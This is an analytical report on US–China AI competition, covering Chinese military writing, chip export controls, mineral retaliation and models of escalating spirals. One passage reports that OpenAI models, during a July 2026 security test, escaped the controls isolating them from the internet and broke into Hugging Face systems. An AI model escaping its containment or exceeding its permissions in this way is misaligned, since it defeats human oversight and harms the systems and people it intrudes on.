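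China's treatment of foreign chips is harder to reconcile with an all-out race. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes that Chinese leaders have put more pressure on AI companies to use domestic hardware than to change how they train their models. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. Giving up that chip was a smaller sacrifice than giving up Nvidia's best would have been. Still, a government that expected AGI to decide the rivalry within two or three years would probably want its developers to have every useful chip. One that expected a contest lasting decades might accept slower progress now so that Washington could not cut off its supply later. The chip policy is therefore evidence against a Chinese sprint, but it is compatible with a patient attempt to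 reach AGI.

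## Chinese estimates of American power and intentions

Chinese officials, military authors, scholars and people in the AI industry write publicly about American AI, but for different readers. Engineers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, mostly write for each other in Chinese. Much of the commentary on the US government's motives is written in English for foreigners.

### The Third Offset and AlphaGo

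In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the American secretary of defense, announced what became the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to preserve the country's military lead with robotics, autonomous systems and other new technology. The first two "offsets" had used nuclear weapons and then precision-guided ones to make up for larger Soviet forces. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese-language military writing, found that the PLA had followed the new strategy closely. The PLA had failed to keep pace when the American military adopted information technology, and its strategists feared another "generational gap" and a "technological surprise attack".

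AlphaGo made an even stronger impression. In March 2016 the program, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The PLA held seminars about the match, though Kania remarks that it usually learns from foreign wars rather than games. Influential strategists took the match as proof that AI could do the kind of planning that war requires. That inference was shaky because, unlike in war, both Go players can see the whole board and the rules never change. Some PLA authors did warn that AI was not "all powerful".

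*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* traces the same reaction through 140 Chinese articles, published from 1988 to 2022, with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Authors showed little interest in the subject until 2015, when the number of articles began to climb. Ninety of the 140 mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, co-author of the most cited article, argued elsewhere that an army could catch up in machinery by updating its equipment, but that with AI, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". Americans who wanted a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb had made much the same argument.

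PLA authors also borrowed American ideas. Kania noticed them using the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and one "on the loop", who only supervises. After the Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, Chinese writers took up "algorithmic warfare", a term from the official name of the project's team. Some foreign analysts see considerable similarities between China's 2017 AI plan and two White House reports from the year before. If they are right, the plan that some Americans read as a bid for dominance was partly adapted from their own government's ideas.

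Chinese authors read the intention behind the Third Offset correctly, since the Pentagon was open about wanting to stay ahead of China and Russia. Their estimates of American capability had weaker support. Hu's 2016 article drew inspiration from both AlphaGo and Deep Green, an American project from the mid-2000s to predict how battles would unfold. But Deep Green was a research project, so it showed that the Pentagon wanted such a tool without establishing that commanders could use one.

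The Third Offset probably steered a Chinese military innovation effort that was already under way. Xi Jinping had called for military innovation in August 2014, three months before Hagel's speech. According to a Hoover Institution paper, China's reaction to the American strategy then shaped the PLA's priorities for innovation.

### Do Chinese military writers think they are behind?

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of these and defence industry researchers wrote 16. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead.

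Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that China's armed forces still kept some of their data on paper. Others noted that China had not fought a war for over 40 years and so lacked combat data for training AI. They considered exercises a poor substitute. The vice chairman of an industry alliance considered Chinese sensors well below the best foreign ones. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick suspects is an overstatement.

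On the Lawfare podcast, Bresnick said Americans worry that China is catching up, while people in China worry that they are still behind and that the gap may be widening. Jervis's work suggests how both worries could be sincere. A Chinese engineer knows about the Chinese navy's paper records but learns about American AI from reports of successful tests. Similarly, an American official who knows how slowly the Pentagon buys software sees Chinese AI in parades and strategy documents.

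Bresnick's method may make Chinese authors look more pessimistic than they are. He chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness. This is sensible because criticising the PLA openly can damage a career, but an engineer can recommend better sensors without thinking that China is behind. His finding about who leads is still fairly credible, because *The US Factor*, which did not select articles for their pessimism, also found authors more concerned with catching up than with overtaking.

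Some of these authors benefit from alarm, which is a stronger reason for caution. Wang Li, who wrote in 2017 that China "urgently needs to catch up" in military AI, worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. The US Air Force had a similar interest in high estimates of Soviet missiles. Outsiders cannot properly check the Chinese estimates, because nobody tests the two countries' military AI side by side, as CAISI does with their commercial models.

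In the simple contest model, a country that thinks it is well behind should ease off. But these authors want China to speed up, and Hu's argument explains why. If falling behind is permanent, losing is so much worse that even a weak competitor should try harder. They also hope to win. Kania quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the PLA's science and technology commission, urging the PLA to seize a chance to "change paradigms", and many of the authors Bresnick studied hoped that AI would let China leapfrog the United States. American hawks and doves can often quote the same article, hawks for these hopes and doves for the complaints.

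Many of the Chinese writers Bresnick reviewed also worried that AI systems were unpredictable or hard to control and could start or escalate a war. This complicates an American assumption that China would be less cautious than the US in using military AI. In 2017 Kania had found little discussion of law or ethics in PLA writing, and thought the PLA might be readier than the US military to take humans out of decisions. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", whose specialists study escalation, so these worries may be less common in the PLA as a whole. Most of the writers he cites still wanted China to develop the weapons.

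Both collections stop at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared and two years before DeepSeek's R1. Some people in the Chinese AI industry have since expressed more confidence. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded to DeepSeek's success by arguing for chip controls, a Chinese AI engineer replied in an essay translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer argues that controls may change the pace of competition but cannot lock China out or give the United States a monopoly. But Zhipu's Tang Jie's warning about a widening gap shows that the industry is no more united than the military authors are.

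### The charge of containment

Official Chinese statements focus more on American motives than on American strength. In July 2025, three days after the White House released its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He did not name the United States, and he proposed a new global organisation for cooperation on AI.

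Party newspapers are blunter. In October 2026 Global Times, a tabloid under the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran a commentary by the director of a Fudan University institute on cyberspace governance. The Department of Homeland Security had just ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's AI from their systems, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry had repeated its complaint that Washington defines national security too broadly. The commentator attributed such measures to "hegemonic anxiety", a belief that the United States is safe only while nobody can challenge its lead, which makes any narrowing of the gap look like an attack.

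The commentator then described a spiral in which American restrictions push China to build up its own technology and defences, Washington treats this as a "new threat", and more restrictions follow. In this account, only Washington misreads the other side, but an American could tell the same story starting with China's military build-up.

Xiao makes a similar but more careful argument and, unlike Global Times, uses the term "security dilemma". She takes four elements from Herz and looks for each in the AI rivalry. The first is anarchy, which she finds in the lack of a binding treaty or world authority governing AI. Neither country is sure what the other intends, and each takes protective measures that the other finds threatening. In her account, the result is less security for everyone, including a greater risk of losing control of the technology.

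Xiao writes that Washington grew wary of China before the AI race, as China launched its industrial plan Made in China 2025, promoted its Belt and Road investments abroad and spent more on high technology. Unlike Global Times, she gives Americans understandable reasons for their fear. But she lists American measures one by one and mentions China's military rise only in passing. A reader in Washington would want her to include the PLA's plans for AI as well.

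One of her proposals would also help Beijing find out what Washington wants. She asks both countries to define the areas where security rules out cooperation and then to stop enlarging them. A government worried only about weapons could accept such a limit more easily than one trying to hold back a rival's whole economy, so if Washington kept to it, Beijing would have credible evidence that American aims were narrow. But AI changes so quickly that a limit drawn in 2022, when outsiders had barely noticed large language models, would have needed revision within months even if the United States had no wider aims.

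In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian (2026) of Peking University doubts that the term "security dilemma" is strong enough. He accepts that each side fears falling behind and treats the other's deployments as pressure to do more. But he thinks both also hope to use AI to shift the balance in their favour, rather than merely preserve the status quo. This is notable from a Chinese scholar, since Beijing normally describes its own military policy as defensive. It also brings his view somewhat closer to the deterrence model.

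Qi is most worried about nuclear weapons. If AI helped the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces, the weaker side might feel that it had to use them before they were destroyed. He wants a channel that the two countries could use during an incident to check whether an AI failure is real, faked or spreading, without first arguing about blame. This looks more achievable than Xiao's limits because neither country would have to give up anything it was building.

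### How Chinese readers took American warnings

In a paper on US-China competition published on 14 May 2026, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". In its preferred scenario, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, which is two to four times its lead of about six months when the paper was published.

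*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused Anthropic of urging Washington to slow down Chinese AI instead of encouraging dialogue. The commentary described Anthropic's advice fairly, but it is harder to say whether anxiety was the motive.

Three weeks later, on 4 June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors, and called for leading laboratories worldwide to be ready to slow down or pause together, with checks on compliance. A Chinese reader who remembered the May paper had good reason to question the company's intentions.

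*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University, focuses heavily on commercial motives. It notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before calling for the pause and released two new models five days after. It interprets much of the company's safety work as branding, including its handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic withheld from the public because it said the model could find thousands of serious software flaws. About 40 organisations were given access at first, and later about 150, including NATO. The analysis treats this as part of a "threat narrative" that promotes Anthropic's skills, and gives less attention to what the model might let the United States do to Chinese networks.

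The analysis draws many of its doubts from Americans. It cites OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", and David Sacks, who accused the company of using talk of danger to suppress cheaper open models. Suspicion of the pause is therefore not unique to China. The analysis also objects that nobody can reliably verify that a laboratory has stopped, which would be a problem even if Anthropic were entirely sincere.

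The commentator in the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper, worried more directly that restraint could be used against China, warning that the language of "arms control" could disguise one-sided limits and write the existing American lead into international rules. But the commentator did not dismiss the danger. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's models had escaped the controls that isolated them from the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commentator argued that such accidents could happen in any country, rather than presenting this one as American recklessness or a secret weapon. The commentary suggested that China and the United States begin with shared incident reporting, tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions, emergency channels and human control of critical systems.

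Chinese technology media can be even more sympathetic. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how AI Era, an influential WeChat account, summarised an essay by Amodei on the dangers of advanced AI. The summary was faithful and earnest, and called him "gentle and elegant", although he is a leading advocate of chip controls and his essay was hostile to the Communist Party. One popular account does not represent the whole country, but the summary shows that a Chinese writer can take Amodei's warning seriously without accepting his politics.

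Xi Jinping himself told the 2026 World AI Forum that countries must refine their measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, had an interest in collecting encouraging quotations. Even so, the head of the Communist Party would have little reason to raise the danger if he thought it was just an American trick. Beijing seems more suspicious of who is proposing restraint, and on what terms, than of the idea that AI could escape control.

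### What open sources leave out

These sources don't show what Xi's advisers tell him in private. Chinese intelligence assessments of American AI are secret. Many of the Chinese writers Bresnick studied probably had no access to the PLA's best information about either country, and those who did could not publish it. Kania adds that the PLA did not appear to have a unified view of AI in 2017, so one general's statement may reflect only his own department's view.

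Censorship distorts the published record in ways that are hard to correct for. An author who thinks American intentions are harmless, or that China started the rivalry, has less freedom to say so than one who blames Washington. Bresnick warns that self-censorship may have changed some articles and that censors may have removed others. This probably makes open sources a better guide to Chinese views of capability than of intentions, because worrying about Chinese sensors can pass for patriotism more easily than trusting Washington can.

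The intended reader matters too. An article in a Chinese military journal is probably not meant to fool Americans, who rarely read such journals. English-language commentaries by Global Times and university institutes are written partly to persuade foreigners, and a skilled lobbyist for Chinese industry would make the same criticisms of chip controls. Readers who rely on translations also see only what someone chose to translate. MIRI picked statements that favour cooperation, and an American committee looking for threats would pick different ones.

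Propaganda can express a real fear. Operation RYaN showed that Soviet leaders in the early 1980s took the danger of American aggression seriously, although a Western official could easily have dismissed their accusations as mere propaganda.

### Is the fear of containment a mistake?

American officials have repeatedly denied that they want to contain China, as President Biden did in Hanoi in September 2023. Other official statements suggest the opposite. In 2021 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the United States needed to work with Europe if it wanted to slow China's rate of innovation. In September 2022, three weeks before the chip controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in some technologies and that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The Trump administration's AI Action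 Plan later called for unchallenged technological dominance.

People in Beijing who believe that Washington has tried to slow Chinese AI are correct. Chhabra (2025), a former technology official under Biden who was by then working for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He complained that the Biden administration had not acted decisively enough. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* calls Biden's policy a "containment strategy".

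It is much less clear that Washington wants to stop China's development as a whole. The controls cover advanced chips and the tools for making them, while a great deal of ordinary trade continues. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had previously allowed. Suspicious Chinese observers can see such sales as containment too, because Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, had said in July that the aim of selling weaker chips was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. His remark justifies some caution, but if both banning chips and selling them count as containment, no American policy could disprove the theory.

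The hardest question is what the attempt to slow China reveals about American intentions. Global Times treats it as proof that the United States wants hegemony. According to Transformer, part of the motive was a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Fear of losing that race would lead a government to restrict chips, but so would a desire for hegemony. On Kydd's reasoning, Chinese officials were right to trust Washington less after the October 2022 chip controls, but they would be wrong to treat the controls as proof of hegemonic aims.

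China would have reason to hesitate over a pause even if it fully trusted American motives. A freeze in 2026 would have left it about half a year behind the United States in models and with far less compute, so mutual restraint was worth less to Beijing than to Washington. A slowdown that restricted the United States more than China, or let China partly catch up first, would remove much of this objection, but it would also be harder to win support for in Washington.

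## Do the two countries' policies follow a spiral?

The Global Times commentator described a spiral that starts with American restrictions, while an American hawk would say it starts with China's military build-up. The dates of the two governments' policies and the reasons officials gave for them provide a rough check on both accounts.

### What each explanation predicts

If the two governments are in a spiral, each should act soon after the other, cite the other's action as its reason, and relax when the other relaxes. If the deterrence model is right about China, Beijing should push ahead where American pressure is weak, hold back where it is strong, and respond to concessions by demanding more. If domestic goals drive both governments, each one's plans should predate the other's moves and continue regardless of them, and their timing should depend on domestic budgets, elections and scandals.

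The best test of whether the two countries' policies follow a spiral is how each government responds when the other eases its restrictions. A government may answer restrictions with restrictions because it is frightened, because it is aggressive, or because it is carrying out plans it already had, and its response to a concession would differ in each case. The reasons officials give are weaker evidence, since a minister who wanted a policy anyway can blame the other side's latest move.

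### China's plans before the chip controls

China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before the US export controls of October 2022. In 2014 its government set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, the State Council's May 2015 industrial plan, aimed to raise the domestic share of core components and materials to 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Washington blacklisted four Chinese supercomputing institutions in February 2015 because it believed their machines were used for nuclear weapons work, but China had already set up the fund by then.

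The government raised 204 billion yuan for the second round of China's state chip fund in 2019, the year Washington blacklisted Huawei, and 344 billion for the third in 2024, after the American chip controls. These increases may be partly a reaction to American pressure, but the rounds came five years apart, as they would in a planned programme, and China's economy was growing too. The first two rounds were each worth about 0.2% of a year's national output and the third about 0.25%. By this measure, American pressure explains only a modest part of the spending, though tax breaks and local subsidies, which are not part of the fund, may have grown faster.

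The swings in Chinese AI policy that Singer and Sheehan describe also have mainly domestic causes. But one of those causes, the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology, depends partly on which chips Washington lets China buy.

### From blacklists to chip controls

Made in China 2025 alarmed Washington, and in March 2018 the US Trade Representative's office based much of its case for tariffs on the plan. The Commerce Department then blacklisted Chinese companies on various official grounds. It listed Huawei in May 2019, mainly over breaches of sanctions on Iran. That October it listed SenseTime, Megvii and other AI companies over their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, and in December 2020 it listed China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, over military ties. Beijing responded mostly with laws that would let it retaliate later, including an export-control law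 that took effect in December 2020.

The October 2022 controls had a stated military purpose. In the press release announcing them, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was restricting high-end chips "used in military applications" and building on earlier actions against individual companies. In the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau cited China's military-civil fusion policy.

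A week after the announcement, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), bureau officials also tied the controls to Jake Sullivan's goal of keeping as large a lead as possible. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) had listed computing among three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade, for economic growth as well as weapons. Officials were therefore responding to a long-running Chinese programme and a general fear of losing the lead, and did not cite any recent Chinese action as the trigger.

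### Minerals and loopholes

China responded slowly at first, then faster. In December 2022 it complained to the World Trade Organization, and in May 2023 it barred the American memory-chip maker Micron from critical infrastructure. That July it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, would require licences from 1 August. Beijing did not name a target, but a former vice commerce minister told the state-run *China Daily* that this was only the start of China's countermeasures.

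Washington tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, and three days later Beijing announced that it would require licences for graphite exports. On 2 December 2024 Washington restricted exports of advanced memory chips and blacklisted 140 more organisations. The next day Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and accused Washington of turning trade into a weapon. These exchanges closely match what the spiral model predicts, although Beijing had presumably prepared its next-day response in advance.

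The American half of the exchange looks different, because officials were reacting to what companies had done under the previous rule. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security justified the October 2023 rules as needed to "close loopholes". Nvidia had designed the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek later trained its V3 model, to stay just inside the 2022 limits by slowing the connections between chips. The new rules used a different measure that covered the H800, and extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop resale. American officials would have had the same reason to act if Beijing had never restricted any minerals.

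Chip controls also differ from the punishments in the spiral model because they can work without changing Chinese behaviour, as long as China gets fewer chips. Officials who want to deny China chips will keep closing gaps in the controls even if Beijing is calm and polite.

### The bargains of 2025

In April 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other several times within about ten days, until the American rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% and the Chinese rate reached 125%. This was a much better example of a spiral than anything in AI policy, though it was mainly a trade dispute. During the dispute, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and weapons, and Washington began requiring a licence for Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weakened AI chip.

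Car factories soon ran short of magnets. In July the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of the deal over magnets.

The next round began on 29 September, when the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* reported that about 1,100 Chinese organisations were already on the list and that the change could affect thousands of subsidiaries worldwide. China's commerce ministry called the rule "extremely egregious". Ten days later it announced rare-earth controls that would cover foreign goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese material by value. It would review exports for advanced chips and military AI case by case. The ministry complained of new American restrictions, but it had probably started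 drafting such an elaborate system before the American rule came out.

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then agreed to a truce with Xi at the end of October. The Commerce Department suspended the ownership rule until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Beijing also suspended its October controls for a year.

If either country was probing for weakness in these exchanges, it could as easily have been the United States as China. The United States widened its blacklistings while China mostly absorbed them, and backed down when China threatened a supply that American factories could not do without. Under the deterrence model, an ambitious state would behave this way, though American hawks assign that role to China.

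China's reaction to the chips themselves is harder to explain with either model. A frightened government should have welcomed H20 sales as reassurance, and an opportunistic one should have bought as many as it could. Instead, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip. After Trump approved the more powerful H200 in December, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had told agents it was not permitted. One domestic reason is to protect Huawei's market, but the *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had also offended officials and helped turn them against the H20.

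The episode also weakens a common claim, made in the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, that denying China American chips will only speed up its search for alternatives. Denying the chips probably does speed up the search, but China kept searching when they were offered again.

### DeepSeek and the rented chips

The homeland security secretary signed the order removing DeepSeek from US civilian agencies on 24 July 2026, and it took effect that month, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. He acted under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains and cited risks including the storage of users' data in China. American newspapers reported the order in October, less than a month after Trump and Xi met in Washington, so readers might mistake it for a sudden cooling after the summit.

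The order also had precedents. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* lists earlier bans by the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states, and a Pentagon agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release. A Chinese product prompted these measures, which did not require a change in Chinese government policy. In a September advisory, American security agencies took a more hostile view of the Chinese state. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that they accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with Beijing's awareness. That is a weaker charge than saying Beijing directed the companies, and the agencies made it after the secretary had signed the order.

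On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Most exports of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need a licence.

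Officials called the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and the gap was not new. In *Emergency Edition*, a ChinaTalk discussion from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a leading customer of American cloud companies and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports country by country, addressed part of the problem that month, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

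Domestic pressure and bargaining with China are both plausible explanations for the timing, and neither involves a Chinese provocation. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a news report on the bdnews24 site, says Lutnick was under pressure after reports that his department had ignored chip smuggling. It adds that Trump often takes punitive measures on technology before meeting Xi.

Beijing threatened countermeasures against the new rule on 17 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders met for an hour two days later, and that China's account of the meeting called for coordination on AI safety without mentioning chips. If the two countries were in a spiral, the new rule should have soured the meeting. Beijing may have cared more about keeping the wider trade truce, which runs to 10 January 2027,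 than about arguing in public.

### One chip, four readings

Even if neither government is copying the other's timetable, each may take whatever the other does as confirmation of its existing policy. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) summarises a study of reactions to DeepSeek in the months after R1 appeared. The study compared four bodies of text: American official documents, articles from Xinhuanet (the website of China's state news agency), discussions on Reddit, and discussions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. It examined how each group connected physical things, such as chips and data centres, to a political story, and which story dominated.

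American officials concluded from DeepSeek's Nvidia chips that some chips were getting past the export controls. Xinhuanet presented the same chips as proof that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only made Chinese companies more inventive. Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

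American and Chinese officials agree that the controls did not stop DeepSeek, but they use this to support opposite policies. Both could have defended the same policies if R1 had been a poor model. American officials could have said the controls were working and should stay, and Chinese officials could have said the country needed its own chips more than ever. Jervis's point that people fit evidence to their beliefs applies to both governments.

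Liu and Widder go further, arguing that talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. In their example, the controls led to the weakened H800, a Chinese company did well with it, and the company's success justified more controls. The timing only partly fits this account, because Washington had already banned the H800 in October 2023, 15 months before R1, and the H20 restriction that followed R1 lasted about three months.

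Their comparison has other limits. A dominant reading doesn't show how many people disagreed with it, and neither Reddit nor Zhihu represents a whole country. The official texts are also poorly matched, because Xinhua speaks for the Chinese state, whereas the American material includes a report by the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, whose members do not run export policy. Zhihu is also censored, but its users do not simply repeat the official line. *One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) compared Zhihu with the party newspaper *People's Daily* from 2011 to 2022 and found that both had become more negative about the United States, but in markedly different ways.

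### Is it an arms race?

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that military AI competition is a security dilemma but not an arms race. He uses political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two rivals of similar strength increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and arms race growth at over 10%. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, roughly 0.7% of its budget, which Scharre thought was far too little to qualify as an arms race.

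Newer figures make the answer less clear. The White House requested $1.01 trillion for national defence in fiscal 2026, an increase of 13%, or about 10% after inflation, which is right at Wallace's threshold. In January 2026 Trump called for $1.5 trillion for the following fiscal year, an increase that would be far above the threshold. But Wallace's definition requires both countries to speed up their military spending, and China's announced military budget has grown by only about 7% a year since 2022.

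Scharre's conclusion holds for military AI, which still accounts for little of the Pentagon's budget requests. The Pentagon's own AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. That is growth of about 31% a year, but the 2024 figure was only about 0.2% of the Pentagon's total request. The $5 billion estimate for 2020 came from Bloomberg Government, which counted more broadly. For 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category that includes many drones as well as software, and even this was about 1.3% of the total.

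Defence spending is weaker evidence about frontier models, because companies build those with private money. Scharre argues that counting this money would strengthen his case against the term "arms race", since most of it does not go into weapons. That is a fair objection to the term, but two countries could still race towards AGI at great risk without straining either one's defence budget.

He is more worried that armed forces will skip tests in order to field AI first. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, and the problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. This shows that armed forces do cut corners, but the pressure came from a funding deadline at home, not from a foreign rival. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* has since provided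 a more direct example, quoting Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that military AI will be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### How much each explanation accounts for

The table sorts the main steps by the reason officials gave and by whether they were answering a recent move by the other government.

| Step | Official reason | Answer to a recent move? | Earlier roots |
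|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2014–15: chip fund and Made in China 2025 | Self-sufficiency and better industry | No | Long-standing industrial policy |
| US, 2019–20: Huawei, AI companies and SMIC | Sanctions breaches, Xinjiang, military ties | Mostly no | Older investigations |
| US, October 2022: chip controls | Chinese military modernisation | No | Company blacklists |
| China, July 2023: gallium and germanium licences announced | National security | Probably | Export-control law of 2020 |
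| US, October 2023: tighter chip limits | Closing loopholes | No | 2022 controls |
| China, December 2024: mineral ban | American misuse of trade restrictions | Yes, one day later | 2023 licences |
| US, April 2025: H20 licences | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers | No | 2022 and 2023 controls |
| US, July 2025: H20 sales resume | Trade deal over magnets | Yes | None |
| US, September 2025: ownership rule | Closing a loophole | No | Similar Treasury rule |
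| China, October 2025: rare-earth controls | National security | Yes, ten days later | April licences |
| Both, November 2025: suspensions | Trade truce | Yes | None |
| US, December 2025: H200 sales allowed | American jobs and technological leadership | No | H20 sales |
| US, July 2026: DeepSeek order | Data security | No | Bans since January 2025 |
| US, November 2026: limits on rented chips | Closing a loophole | No | Gap known by January 2025 |

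Domestic goals and older plans explain the largest share of the two countries' policies. They explain why China's chip programme came first and why it continued when Washington offered better chips. They also explain most of the American tightening, if closing gaps in existing rules counts as carrying out an older plan.

The spiral model explains China's mineral restrictions well, and perhaps some of the growth in its chip fund. But in AI policy, the reactions have mostly been China's. Beijing responded to American chip rules, but none of the American rules in the table was a response to Chinese retaliation.

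The deterrence model best fits the behavior of companies. Chinese developers bought chips designed to fit under the limits and rented others abroad, using each gap as the model predicts. But a company that simply needed chips would have done the same, so this is weak evidence about Beijing's ambitions. Among governments, the clearest case of one side giving way to pressure is the American retreat over magnets.

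Quick reactions are easier to see in such a list than slow ones. Made in China 2025 worried Washington for years before the chip controls, and American blacklists may have convinced Chinese leaders that they could never again rely on foreign suppliers. A spiral that unfolded over a decade would look much like two governments following their own plans. Beijing's threat of 17 November offers a clearer test. If Beijing restricts minerals again because of the new chip limits, and Washington gives that as its reason for its next round of restrictions, that will be a full turn of the spiral in AI policy.

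## Who gains when the threat looks larger or smaller

If domestic goals explain most of what the two governments have done, it matters who at home gains when the rival looks frightening or harmless. People who know better often fail to expose an exaggeration before it does much damage, even in a democracy, where they should be able to.

### How exaggeration survives open debate

Kaufmann (2004) listed signs of inflation in the case for invading Iraq and asked why Americans did so little to challenge it. One of his answers is that the White House controlled the secret evidence. Shortly before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the Bush administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons but withheld 40 caveats and dissents. Presidents also have more authority on foreign policy than outside experts, and politicians fear looking soft. More than 30 senators and 100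 representatives attended hearings on Iraq that summer and autumn, and none questioned the claims about Saddam Hussein's intentions or his supposed nuclear programme.

People who overstated the danger from Iraq faced few consequences. A year after the invasion, searchers had found no weapons of mass destruction, yet 57% of Americans still believed Iraq had possessed them. In a July 2003 poll, half of respondents said they would be less likely to accept such claims from President Bush in future, but 45% said they would be just as likely. An official who warns of an attack that never comes can also claim that the warning prevented it, while one who dismissed a real threat has no such excuse.

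Scholars disagree about which cause mattered most. In *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann defended competing explanations. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) identifies the silencing of the opposition, rather than presidential power or public fear, as the main cause. Control of secrets does not explain exaggerated claims about Chinese AI models well, because anyone can download and test many of them. It better explains exaggerated claims about Beijing's intentions, or about distillation, where American companies hold the logs.

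Politicians' silence about whether China is racing may explain more of the threat inflation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a Senate hearing from May 2025 at which the Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, said America had to beat China in the AI race and the senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said "we want to win against China". The parties disagree about how much to regulate AI, but a politician from either would take a risk by suggesting that China might not be racing.

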